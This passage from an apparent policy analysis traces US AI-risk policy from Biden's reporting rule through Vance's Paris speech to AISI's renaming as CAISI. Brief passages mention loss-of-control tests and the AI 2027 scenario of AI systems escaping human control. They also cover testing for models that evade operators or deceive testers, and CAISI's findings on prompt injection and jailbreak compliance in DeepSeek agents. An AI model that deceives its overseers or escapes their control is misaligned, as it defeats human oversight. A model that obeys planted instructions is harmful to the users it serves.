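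3. The company would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that each quarter, for seven quarters, before it could stop.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This would be a small expense for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars or more on a single model.

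This makes "paralyze" a poor description of what the rule would have required. Opponents had a better argument about where it might lead, since anyone who didn't want further regulation had reason to oppose a first step toward it. Charlie Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, supported the rule and called it an important first step in regulating frontier models. He pointed out that the department's questions would not be limited to the listed topics and that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for refusing to answer.

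No leading developer objected to compulsory reporting in principle. Bullock found that Anthropic had asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted limits on what the Commerce Department could collect and how it could use the information. The resistance came mainly from Republican politicians and libertarian groups. The industry's mild opposition weakens the case for treating the reporting duty as evidence that Biden took the risks seriously, because he faced less resistance in imposing it.

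Commerce officials justified the rule almost entirely in terms of national defense. They argued that weapons makers would need to build advanced AI into their products and that the government had to know which models were reliable and secure enough. They also wanted to know whether the government should act to "stimulate development" of such models. They planned to collect the same kinds of test results the Biden order had listed, including results on self-replication. They had good legal reasons to justify the rule this way, because the law they relied on, the Defense Production Act, concerns the country's industrial base. Still, the most binding safety measure of the Biden years was already written in the language of security and competitiveness, so finding that language in a 2025 document does not by itself show that anyone had changed or disguised the policy.

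The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Bullock expected the department to adopt some version of the rule soon, but it never did. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not finalized. By revoking the order, Trump removed the instruction behind the proposal, and he didn't need a new rulemaking to stop it.

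### Whether any model had crossed the threshold

No model released before 20 January 2025 is known to have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power developers use, identifies Grok-3 as the first model above that threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the month after the revocation.

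| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 36% |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google, 2023) | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 50% |
| Grok-3 (xAI, February 2025) | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 460% |

These figures come from Epoch AI's model-by-model list and aren't equally reliable. Meta published enough detail about Llama for a fairly precise estimate, and Epoch also rates its Grok-3 figure as precise. Epoch inferred some of the others partly from how well the models scored on standard tests, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it. If the figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is too low by that much, the model was just over the threshold. Epoch has no estimate for OpenAI's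 o1, which came out in 2024.

The duty to report began with training rather than release. At the start of January 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reported a post in which Musk said the main stage of Grok 3's training was complete. So a company had probably crossed the threshold some weeks before the model's release, while the Biden order was still in force.

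The drafters probably set the threshold with the next generation of models in mind. A defender of the shallow reading could argue that Biden had set it too high to affect anyone, since Commerce wrote in September 2024 that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But the first model above the threshold arrived about sixteen months after Biden signed the order, and in May 2025 Epoch projected around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Trump removed the duty just as it was beginning to apply to finished models.

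### Weak legal footing and the part Congress played

Critics said from the start that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the act was an emergency law that officials shouldn't use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to military production. Bullock quotes a similar objection from President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that using the same section of the act in peacetime to collect companies' data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

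Bullock thought these were fair objections to the policy but poor legal arguments. Congress had defined "national defense" broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used the law for purposes such as supplying natural gas to California during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. Permanent reporting was new, since officials had mostly used this section for one-time studies of an industry, including one of AI in 1994. Ideally, he thought, Congress would have passed a law explicitly authorizing the reporting system.

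The order was easy to revoke, but that may not mean Biden was insincere. He had asked for legislation, and when Congress didn't pass it, he had to use the powers he already held. On this view, Congress was responsible for the order's weak legal basis. The argument is convincing as far as legislation goes.

It is less convincing for the reporting rule, because Commerce didn't need a vote to finish it. The department took more than seven months to get from the survey to a proposal, and it had 101 days between the close of comments and Trump taking office. By then, finishing the rule quickly was also risky. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress and president can cancel a recently completed regulation by simple majority votes and a signature, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar one without new legislation. A rule finished that winter would have been easy to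 cancel, and its cancellation could have restricted a later administration that wanted to try again. The delay that mattered was in the first half of 2024, but slow rulemaking is so common that this delay doesn't prove indifference.

The same bureau did finish a different AI regulation in Biden's last days, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set worldwide limits on exports of advanced AI chips. The comparison isn't quite fair, since export rules can skip the usual notice and comment, but it fits the reports that competition with China came first in private.

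Being a finished regulation gave the chip rule, known as the Diffusion Rule, limited protection. The Trump administration announced in a May 2025 press release that it wouldn't enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. Its survival was mostly formal because nobody was enforcing it, but companies still had to take it into account. The reporting rule left companies with no comparable obligation.

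### What Trump left standing

The list of 20 January omitted several major Biden documents on AI. The new White House probably had time to add them, since the list included actions from Biden's final week. It revoked Executive Order 14143, on jobs for former AmeriCorps members, but not Executive Order 14144, on cybersecurity, which Biden had signed on the same day. It also left in place his order of 14 January on building AI data centers. The White House may have meant to keep these documents, or it may have wanted specialists to review them first. Its later decisions are better evidence of which it intended.

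Neither January order revoked the October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, but Trump ordered his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum from the Biden years for harm to national security, "domestic resilience, and American values", and to recommend by 6 March 2025 which to rescind. The review of actions under the Biden order arguably covered the AI memorandum too, since Biden had issued it to carry out one of that order's instructions. Presidents don't have to publish their decisions on such documents, so its formal status is hard to establish from outside. Its practical force depended largely on AISI, because the Biden White House had described the memorandum as the institute's "formal charter".

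Trump revoked the January 2025 order on data centers on 23 July 2025, through section 4 of Executive Order 14318, according to Counsel Stack, and replaced it with his own policy on data center permits. He kept much of the cybersecurity order, also from January 2025, but amended it on 6 June 2025 in Executive Order 14306, whose title begins "Sustaining Select Efforts". He cut Biden's pilot programs for using AI in cyber defense but kept an instruction that agencies include flaws in AI software in their normal work on vulnerabilities.

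The budget office's rules are the best place to compare old and new text. Biden's memo M-24-10 set safeguards for agencies using AI in ways that could affect people's rights or safety, and M-24-18 covered buying AI. On 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline, the office replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22.

| Subject | Biden memos, 2024 | Trump memos, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need extra safeguards | Two classes, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One class, "high-impact", covering much the same ground |
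| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Required |
| Human oversight and a way to appeal | Required, with some exceptions | Required, with some exceptions |
| Discrimination | Separate duties to assess and reduce it | No separate duties; effects on civil rights can still make a use high-impact |
| Chief AI officers and public lists of uses | Required | Kept |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
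| Purchasing | Managing risk and promoting competition | Competition and speed, with a preference for American AI |

Much of the structure survived, including the rule that an agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet the safeguards unless it has a waiver. The new officials removed the separate duties on discrimination and postponed the deadline by sixteen months. This gives the preservation reading only modest support. Officials who regarded every Biden safeguard as an obstacle to dominance could have removed them all, but an administration that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly also needs the systems to work, and it can require testing without sharing Biden's concerns.

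Taken one by one, the documents ended up as follows.

| Biden measure | January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Agencies froze work under it |
| Proposed reporting rule | Lost the order behind it | Never finalized |
| National security memorandum | Under review | No revocation in the January orders; formal status unclear |
| Data center order | Left in force | Revoked and replaced in July 2025 |
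| Cybersecurity order | Left in force | Amended in June 2025, with part of its AI content kept |
| Rules on agencies' use and purchase of AI | Sent for revision | Replaced in April 2025, with most safeguards kept |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Left in force | Not enforced from May 2025; still legally in effect in May 2026, according to Pillsbury |

How work on each type of risk fared is more informative than the number of documents that survived. Some of the work on cyberattacks continued under an order that Trump chose to amend rather than revoke. The specific duties on discrimination disappeared from rules that otherwise changed less, as the partisan reading would predict. Work on loss of control fared worse than work on cyberattacks. Commerce's survey and its proposed rule were the government's only compulsory means of learning about tests for self-replication, and Trump did not replace them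 with another federal requirement in 2025. From then on, what officials learned about that danger depended on what developers agreed to share and on whether the government kept a team able to test for it.

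## Vice President Vance's speech in Paris

Trump's January 2025 orders contain almost nothing on whether AI is dangerous. His administration's first long public statement on the subject was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The summit was the third in an international series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea continued in Seoul in May 2024.

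Four days before the speech, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that nobody from AISI's technical staff would travel with Vance. It cited three unnamed people, two of them close to the planning. Two officials from the White House science office, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, remained on the delegation. The administration had cancelled trips by Commerce Department and Homeland Security officials in general, so it may not have singled out the institute. AISI's absence from this event fits the partisan reading, in which Biden-era teams would lose their role, but it is little evidence of whether the institute's staff were still testing models.

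### Four points

The full transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), runs to 2,364 words and lasts about fifteen minutes. Near the start Vance said he was not there "to talk about AI safety", and added that this had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. The French hosts had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the name, so he was partly describing the agenda they had set. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and he made four points:

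1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the preferred partner of other countries and businesses.
2. Too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
4. The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it created jobs.

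Only the third point describes a harm AI could do, which is censorship. Vance spent much of the speech on regulation and named two European Union laws. He complained that the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He also said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, left small firms with endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users. He did not mention the EU's AI Act, the law that deals most directly with the dangers of AI.

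Vance's most dismissive line about safety came in a passage on energy. He said that too many allied countries were losing their industry and pushing reliable power off their grids, and that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He was scornful of people who worry about safety, but he was comparing priorities for governments and offered no argument that the dangers are small.

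### The charge against large companies

Vance then said that those demanding the strictest regulation were very often companies that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

This reasoning is familiar from other industries. A large company can absorb compliance costs that would ruin a small one, so strict rules may protect it from competition, which gives it a motive to exaggerate the danger the rules are meant to address. That is a good reason to check what such companies say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

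Vance's argument fits the Biden order poorly. The Commerce Department's draft reporting rule would have applied only to the few companies training the largest models, so it would have put a small burden on incumbents and none on most of "the startups and the grad students" he promised to protect. His argument is stronger against laws like the GDPR that apply to firms of every size.

The incumbents also disagreed in Paris. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sky News during the summit that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", as the Washington think tank CSIS reported in *France’s AI Action Summit*. Only Amodei's complaint fits Vance's picture of a leading company pressing for more attention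 to safety.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made a similar charge in a statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs hype their products as uniquely dangerous and then ask the government to save them from themselves. Cruz went further than Vance had in Paris by also calling the existential dangers "all theoretical".

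### Which dangers Vance denied, passed over and affirmed

Vance's plainest denial was about jobs. He said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talk about replacing workers miss the point. He gave little evidence for this prediction beyond the claim that most immediate uses of AI supplement people's work. He also promised workers the best training in the world and a "seat at the table" in major policy decisions, which would make sense even if some jobs did disappear.

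Vance treated Western governments' talk of misinformation as a pretext for censoring adults. But he also warned that hostile states had used AI to rewrite history, censor speech and spread propaganda that undermines other countries' security. He thus accepted that AI can help to manipulate people, and blamed foreign governments for it. His concern about bias also differed from that of the Biden order, which addressed unfair treatment in courts, hiring and housing. His example was image generators that had depicted George Washington as black.

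Vance didn't mention biological or chemical weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks, or loss of control. Omitting these risks isn't the same as denying them, since he had announced a different subject and had fifteen minutes. But cyberattacks and biological weapons had been central to the Biden administration's warnings, and a speaker who shared that concern could have mentioned them briefly.

The dangers Vance affirmed without reservation were theft and hostile use. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance. His administration would guard American AI and chips "from theft and misuse", work with allies to extend the protection, and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". With that last phrase he conceded that some AI capabilities could endanger the whole population, but he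 didn't say which ones. He may have meant weapons and cyberattacks, or only a stronger foreign army.

Near the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, and that AI too "could be conceived of as dangerous". He added that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

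Vance's comparison of AI to a sword fits theft and misuse, where the danger depends on who has the technology, but not loss of control, where a system acts against the wishes of whoever runs it, even a well-meaning American company. Biden's October 2024 memorandum covered theft, foreign misuse and unintended model behavior; Vance raised the first two and left out the third.

This gives the preservation reading some early support, since a senior official was already describing AI as a security danger in February 2025. But Biden's officials had warned about rivals acquiring American AI in much the same terms, so Vance carried over a concern that the two administrations had shared all along.

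### The Bletchley declaration and the Paris statement

The United States had endorsed much stronger language fifteen months earlier, when it signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories traced the danger to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to test them.

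The declaration committed no government to a particular law. Governments could each follow their own approach and were asked to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" one. Signing it was little better as evidence of a government's sincerity than Harris's London speech.

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, has different priorities, including wider access to AI, open and ethical systems, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, and sustainability. It contains no warning of catastrophe. One paragraph says that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and notes the voluntary commitments made there. CSIS therefore went slightly too far in writing that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents, but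 the statement does not explain what the danger is.

| Risk | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Paris statement, February 2025 | Vance's speech, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Fairness and "bias mitigation" | Inequality and gender equality; no mention of bias | "Ideological bias" only |
| Disinformation | Deceptive content; frontier models may amplify it | Risks to "information integrity" | A pretext for censorship at home, a threat when it comes from hostile states |
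| Jobs | Employment listed as one area where AI is in use | A network of observatories to study the effects | Denied |
| Cyberattack | "Especially concerned" | Absent | Absent |
| Biological and chemical weapons | "Especially concerned" about biotechnology | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Absent | Absent |

The statement that the United States refused to sign and the speech explaining the US approach look the same in the last three rows. The statement left out the warning about catastrophic harm made at Bletchley, yet 23 of the 29 Bletchley signatories, counting the European Union as one, also signed in Paris. They included France, India and China, each of which had the same leader on both occasions. The six that did not sign in Paris were the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

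An American election can't explain why the summit's statement left out the warning made at Bletchley in 2023. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis by a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes the emphasis on competition and growth as a significant change from earlier policymaking. France had its own reasons to encourage that emphasis. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote his country as a leader in AI and announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to CSIS. The summit was also much larger, with over 1,000 participants against about 100 at Bletchley, and a text that has to satisfy more governments tends to be vaguer. The statement didn't withdraw the warning, and it praised the Bletchley meeting. Even so, the omission supports part of the shallow reading, because it shows how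 easily the 2023 language could be dropped once a host government wanted to discuss something else.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The American government declined to give its reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS reported that American officials objected to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The opening section of the order that revoked Biden's AI policy also targeted diversity programs and climate policy. If CSIS is right, the refusal fits the partisan reading well. The refusal is poor evidence that the administration rejected Bletchley's warnings about frontier models, since the Paris statement didn't repeat them.

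Britain also refused to sign the declaration, but gave almost the opposite explanation. A government spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners.

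Britain's stated objection was that the text contained too little about danger. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration vague and unambitious. Governments with very different views of AI risk could therefore refuse to sign.

### Supporters and critics

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* makes the most developed case for the speech. It describes Biden's approach as "fundamentally fear-based" and accuses some interest groups at earlier summits of trying to slow or even pause AI development. It argues that heavy regulation has left Europe without leading technology companies, and that if American companies go the same way, China and other autocracies will supply technology designed for repression instead. Too much caution, in its view, therefore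 endangers liberty and security. This is a strong objection to rules that would slow companies down, but a much weaker one to a duty to report test results.

Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The Chamber wanted rules that responded to particular risks and relied mainly on existing law. Richards used the speech to argue for a single national strategy in place of separate state laws. He cited Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as a sign that other countries were changing their approach, although the institute's fundamental objectives stayed the same.

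Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, gave more attention to Vance's remark that safety concerns had not gone out the window. Hodges, who worked on technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation, thought Vance was addressing the European Union, large technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party at once.

European leaders disagreed with Vance less than the coverage suggested. Macron said AI needed rules to move forward, but he too presented it as an opportunity. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke directly after Vance, who didn't stay to listen. She said that AI "has to be safe" but promised in the same speech to cut red tape. The bluntest warning that the Los Angeles Times reported came from the French admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander. He thought people would eventually need some way to control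 AI, or they would "lose control of everything".

Campaigners directed much of their criticism at the summit as a whole. AI models had become far more capable since Bletchley, and the campaigners mainly argued that the need for safeguards had grown too. A week before the summit, more than a hundred contributors led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had released the first International AI Safety Report, a review of AI's capabilities and risks. The critics were right that neither Vance nor the Paris statement pointed to new evidence that the dangers described in 2023 had turned out to be smaller, so new findings about AI are unlikely to explain the change of language.

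### A belief about risk or a position on regulation

Like Harris, Vance had little to lose by giving his speech, so the speech alone is weak evidence of what he believed. His statements to other audiences are more useful.

On 11 July 2024, while still a senator, Vance attended a Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI. Miller (2024) published the proceedings in *Transcript*, and Axios (2024) reported that Vance was skeptical of AI regulation there and said it would entrench the large technology companies. He said this to an American audience seven months before Paris, so he hadn't invented the argument to put pressure on Europe. It appears to be a settled belief about regulation, but we can learn little from it about how dangerous he thought AI was.

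Vance said more about AI's dangers in May 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, an episode of *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*. He held to his Paris position on jobs, giving the example of bank tellers, whose work changed but did not vanish when cash machines arrived. He was more worried about how AI would affect the way people relate to one another.

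Vance and Douthat also discussed "AI 2027", a scenario that a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had published the month before. Vance said he had read it. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly while the United States and China race. In one of its two endings, the systems escape human control and kill nearly everyone. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and Americans could end up subject to Chinese AI.

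Vance treated the scenario as a hard strategic problem when he could easily have dismissed it as absurd, which is mild evidence that he thought loss of control was possible. His answer also shows which fear he put first, and Axios had reported a similar priority among Biden's officials. The two administrations' views on a pause may have been closer than their speeches were.

The Paris speech is best understood mainly as a statement of Vance's position on regulation, especially in Europe. It drew on beliefs about incumbents and jobs that seem sincere, but it is poor evidence that he thought advanced AI was safe.

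### Sacks and Kratsios

Two other officials took the same position later in 2025 and were more willing to dismiss the danger itself. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X in August that the "doomer" forecasts had been wrong. He argued that they had predicted one leading model would rapidly improve itself and leave its competitors far behind, while the best models from several companies were close in capability. Evidence can test this claim, unlike Vance's remark about "hand-wringing", but the claim bears mainly on whether one company will pull ahead. Several companies with equally capable models could each have trouble controlling them, and a comparison of models in the summer of 2025 couldn't show what later ones would do.

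In October, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that some fear of AI was appropriate. Sacks then accused the company of using fear to win regulations that suited it. He was applying Vance's argument about incumbents to a specific company, and it had the same limitation, since Anthropic's motives don't determine whether Clark was right.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, spoke to the United Nations Security Council on 24 September 2025. He rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. He also listed existential risk, along with social equity and climate alarm, as an ideological fixation that hindered progress. Of all these remarks, that list gives the clearest support for the partisan reading, because Kratsios treated a technical question about controlling AI as part of the other side's political program.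 He repeated his rejection of global governance in New Delhi in February 2026, at the summit that followed the one in Paris. Less than four months later, Trump signed his June 2026 order on voluntary pre-release testing.

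## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department body that tests AI models opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Outsiders can compare its tasks, funding and published tests before and after Trump's officials removed the word "safety", and that comparison is a better test of the preservation reading than any speech.

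### Who created the institute

Harris announced AISI two days after Biden signed his order. The Department of Commerce (2023) said in its launch release that it would set up the institute inside NIST. The institute would develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers places to test for new risks and work with similar institutes in allied countries, including Britain.

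The Commerce Department founded AISI to support the work on testing guidelines that the Biden order had assigned to the department and NIST. The order doesn't mention an AI safety institute, and NIST's (2024) timeline lists the order in October and the institute in November. News reports often credit the order with creating AISI, as MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, did in 2025. *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) makes the same error and also misdates the order to November.

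Revoking the order therefore didn't close AISI. No statute had created it either, so a commerce secretary could rename it and change its tasks with a press release, much as an earlier secretary had launched it.

AISI still had close ties to Biden's program. When the Department of Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly and Elham Tabassi as the institute's first leaders, Biden's economic adviser Lael Brainard called Kelly "a key contributor to the design and implementation" of the order. In May 2024, as the Seoul summit began, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released the institute's strategy and announced plans for a global network of such institutes on the same day. The strategy covered a "spectrum of risks", including those to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

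In August 2024, AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year it published the results of tests it had run with the British institute on one model from each company, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The last area is relevant to loss of control because a model that can do AI research could help build more capable models with less human involvement.

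### Threatened cuts and a new research agreement

Kelly left shortly after Trump took office. In February 2025, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting AISI in its mass firings of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with less job protection. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was new. But the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, was targeting such employees across the government, so the threat to AISI's staff is weak evidence of what anyone thought of AI testing.

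The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also just praised NIST, the agency that housed the institute, at his confirmation hearing. He said it had "some of the greatest scientists in the world" and that they understood AI (Fortune, 2025). Axios later reported that by May, AISI had narrowly escaped major cuts.

The first documented change to the institute's work came in March, when NIST sent a new research agreement to the AISI consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organizations that advised the institute on measurement. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members, according to a Wired article that EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST instead asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

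Wired reported that NIST had deleted the three terms from a standard agreement with partners. The agreement sets out what the agency wants but does not forbid partners to study anything else. Some later accounts made this sound like a ban on using the terms. Biometric Update, a trade site, wrote that NIST had instructed scientists to remove all references to them from their objectives.

Besides changing the agreement's vocabulary, NIST removed the development of tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labeling synthetic material. Authentication had been one of the tasks in the 2023 launch release, so NIST was already dropping work on disinformation three months before the institute was renamed.

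### A draft name that kept "Safety"

In May 2025, two people told Axios that the administration planned to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the center kept largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* also reported that both Republicans and Democrats had regarded the institute as important.

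If the report was accurate, some of Trump's officials were willing to keep the word "safety" three months after Vance's Paris speech, which suggests that Republicans had not uniformly rejected the term by then. Someone evidently objected before the announcement, but the available accounts don't give the person's identity or reasons.

Lutnick announced the final name, CAISI, on 3 June in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he said CAISI would make sure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

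The complaint didn't describe AISI very well, since the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. Lutnick may have meant Biden's AI policy in general, or wanted to present a modest reorganization as a break with the past. He also said the center would look for vulnerabilities and threats in systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad", so he accepted that American models might have dangerous flaws too.

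### The old and new tasks

The June 2025 release gave CAISI six tasks. MeriTalk and SSTI, an organization that follows science and technology policy, both reproduced the list in full. The table compares the six tasks with AISI's tasks in the 2023 launch release, the May 2024 strategy and Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum.

| Subject | AISI, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
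| Contact with industry | Main government contact for pre-release testing | "Primary point of contact" for testing and research | Kept |
| Testing of American models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Kept |
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Named in the memorandum | Named as "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Guidelines and standards | For safety, security and testing | For security, plus voluntary industry standards | Narrowed |
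| Loss of control | "System autonomy" | Not named | Dropped from the list |
| Individual rights | Named in the strategy | Not named | Dropped |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authentication | Not named | Dropped |
| Foreign models | No separate task at launch | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" | Added |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with allied institutes | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments | Largely replaced |

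The institute formally kept most of its testing program. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, written the week of the announcement, judged its main role "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission with bipartisan support.

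Carvao (2025) disagreed in an opinion piece that July, though he had been more positive in June. He argued that the renaming marked a move from long-term risk reduction and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition.

Different parts of the table support the two views. MacKenzie is right about dangerous capabilities, since a team that tested whether models could help with cyberattacks in December 2024 still had that job in June 2025. Carvao is right about the center's public purpose. Lobbying against foreign regulation is a strange job for a testing body, because finding a serious flaw in an American model may give foreign governments a reason to regulate it. An institute with both jobs therefore has some incentive to keep quiet about the flaws it finds.

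The missing reference to autonomy is harder to interpret. Under the new text, CAISI is to focus on demonstrable risks "such as" the three named, so staff could still test whether a model evades its operators. The word "demonstrable" could limit this work, though. Researchers can already measure how much a model helps someone attack a network, while much of the concern about loss of control is about future systems. Managers could therefore exclude the work if they were skeptical of it, or allow it once an experiment showed a model deceiving its testers.

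CAISI also had to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from rival countries. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a system behave differently from what its user expects. The fear here is sabotage by a foreign developer, whereas in loss of control nobody intends the behavior. But in both cases testers have to find behavior that a model doesn't show under ordinary testing, so work on Chinese models could preserve some expertise relevant to loss of control. Concern about disinformation also partly survived as concern about foreign influence, as it had in Vance's speech.

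### What the center tested

Test results are better evidence than a mission statement of what the institute did, because a mission statement only shows what officials wanted it to do. The results are especially useful for the period between January 2025 and the arrival of Mythos in spring 2026, when the relearning explanation predicts little testing.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had fixed two security flaws that CAISI staff had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws could have taken control of the computer session the agent was using. The work continued the relationship that AISI had formed with OpenAI a year earlier.

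At the end of that month, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly harmful requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often.

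Much of this counted as AI safety under the definition in Biden's October 2024 memorandum. CAISI was therefore still measuring a safety problem, but presented the results as a warning against foreign technology. An agency charged with promoting American dominance has an obvious interest in such a finding. But anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat much of the work, so inventing results would have been a considerable risk for CAISI.

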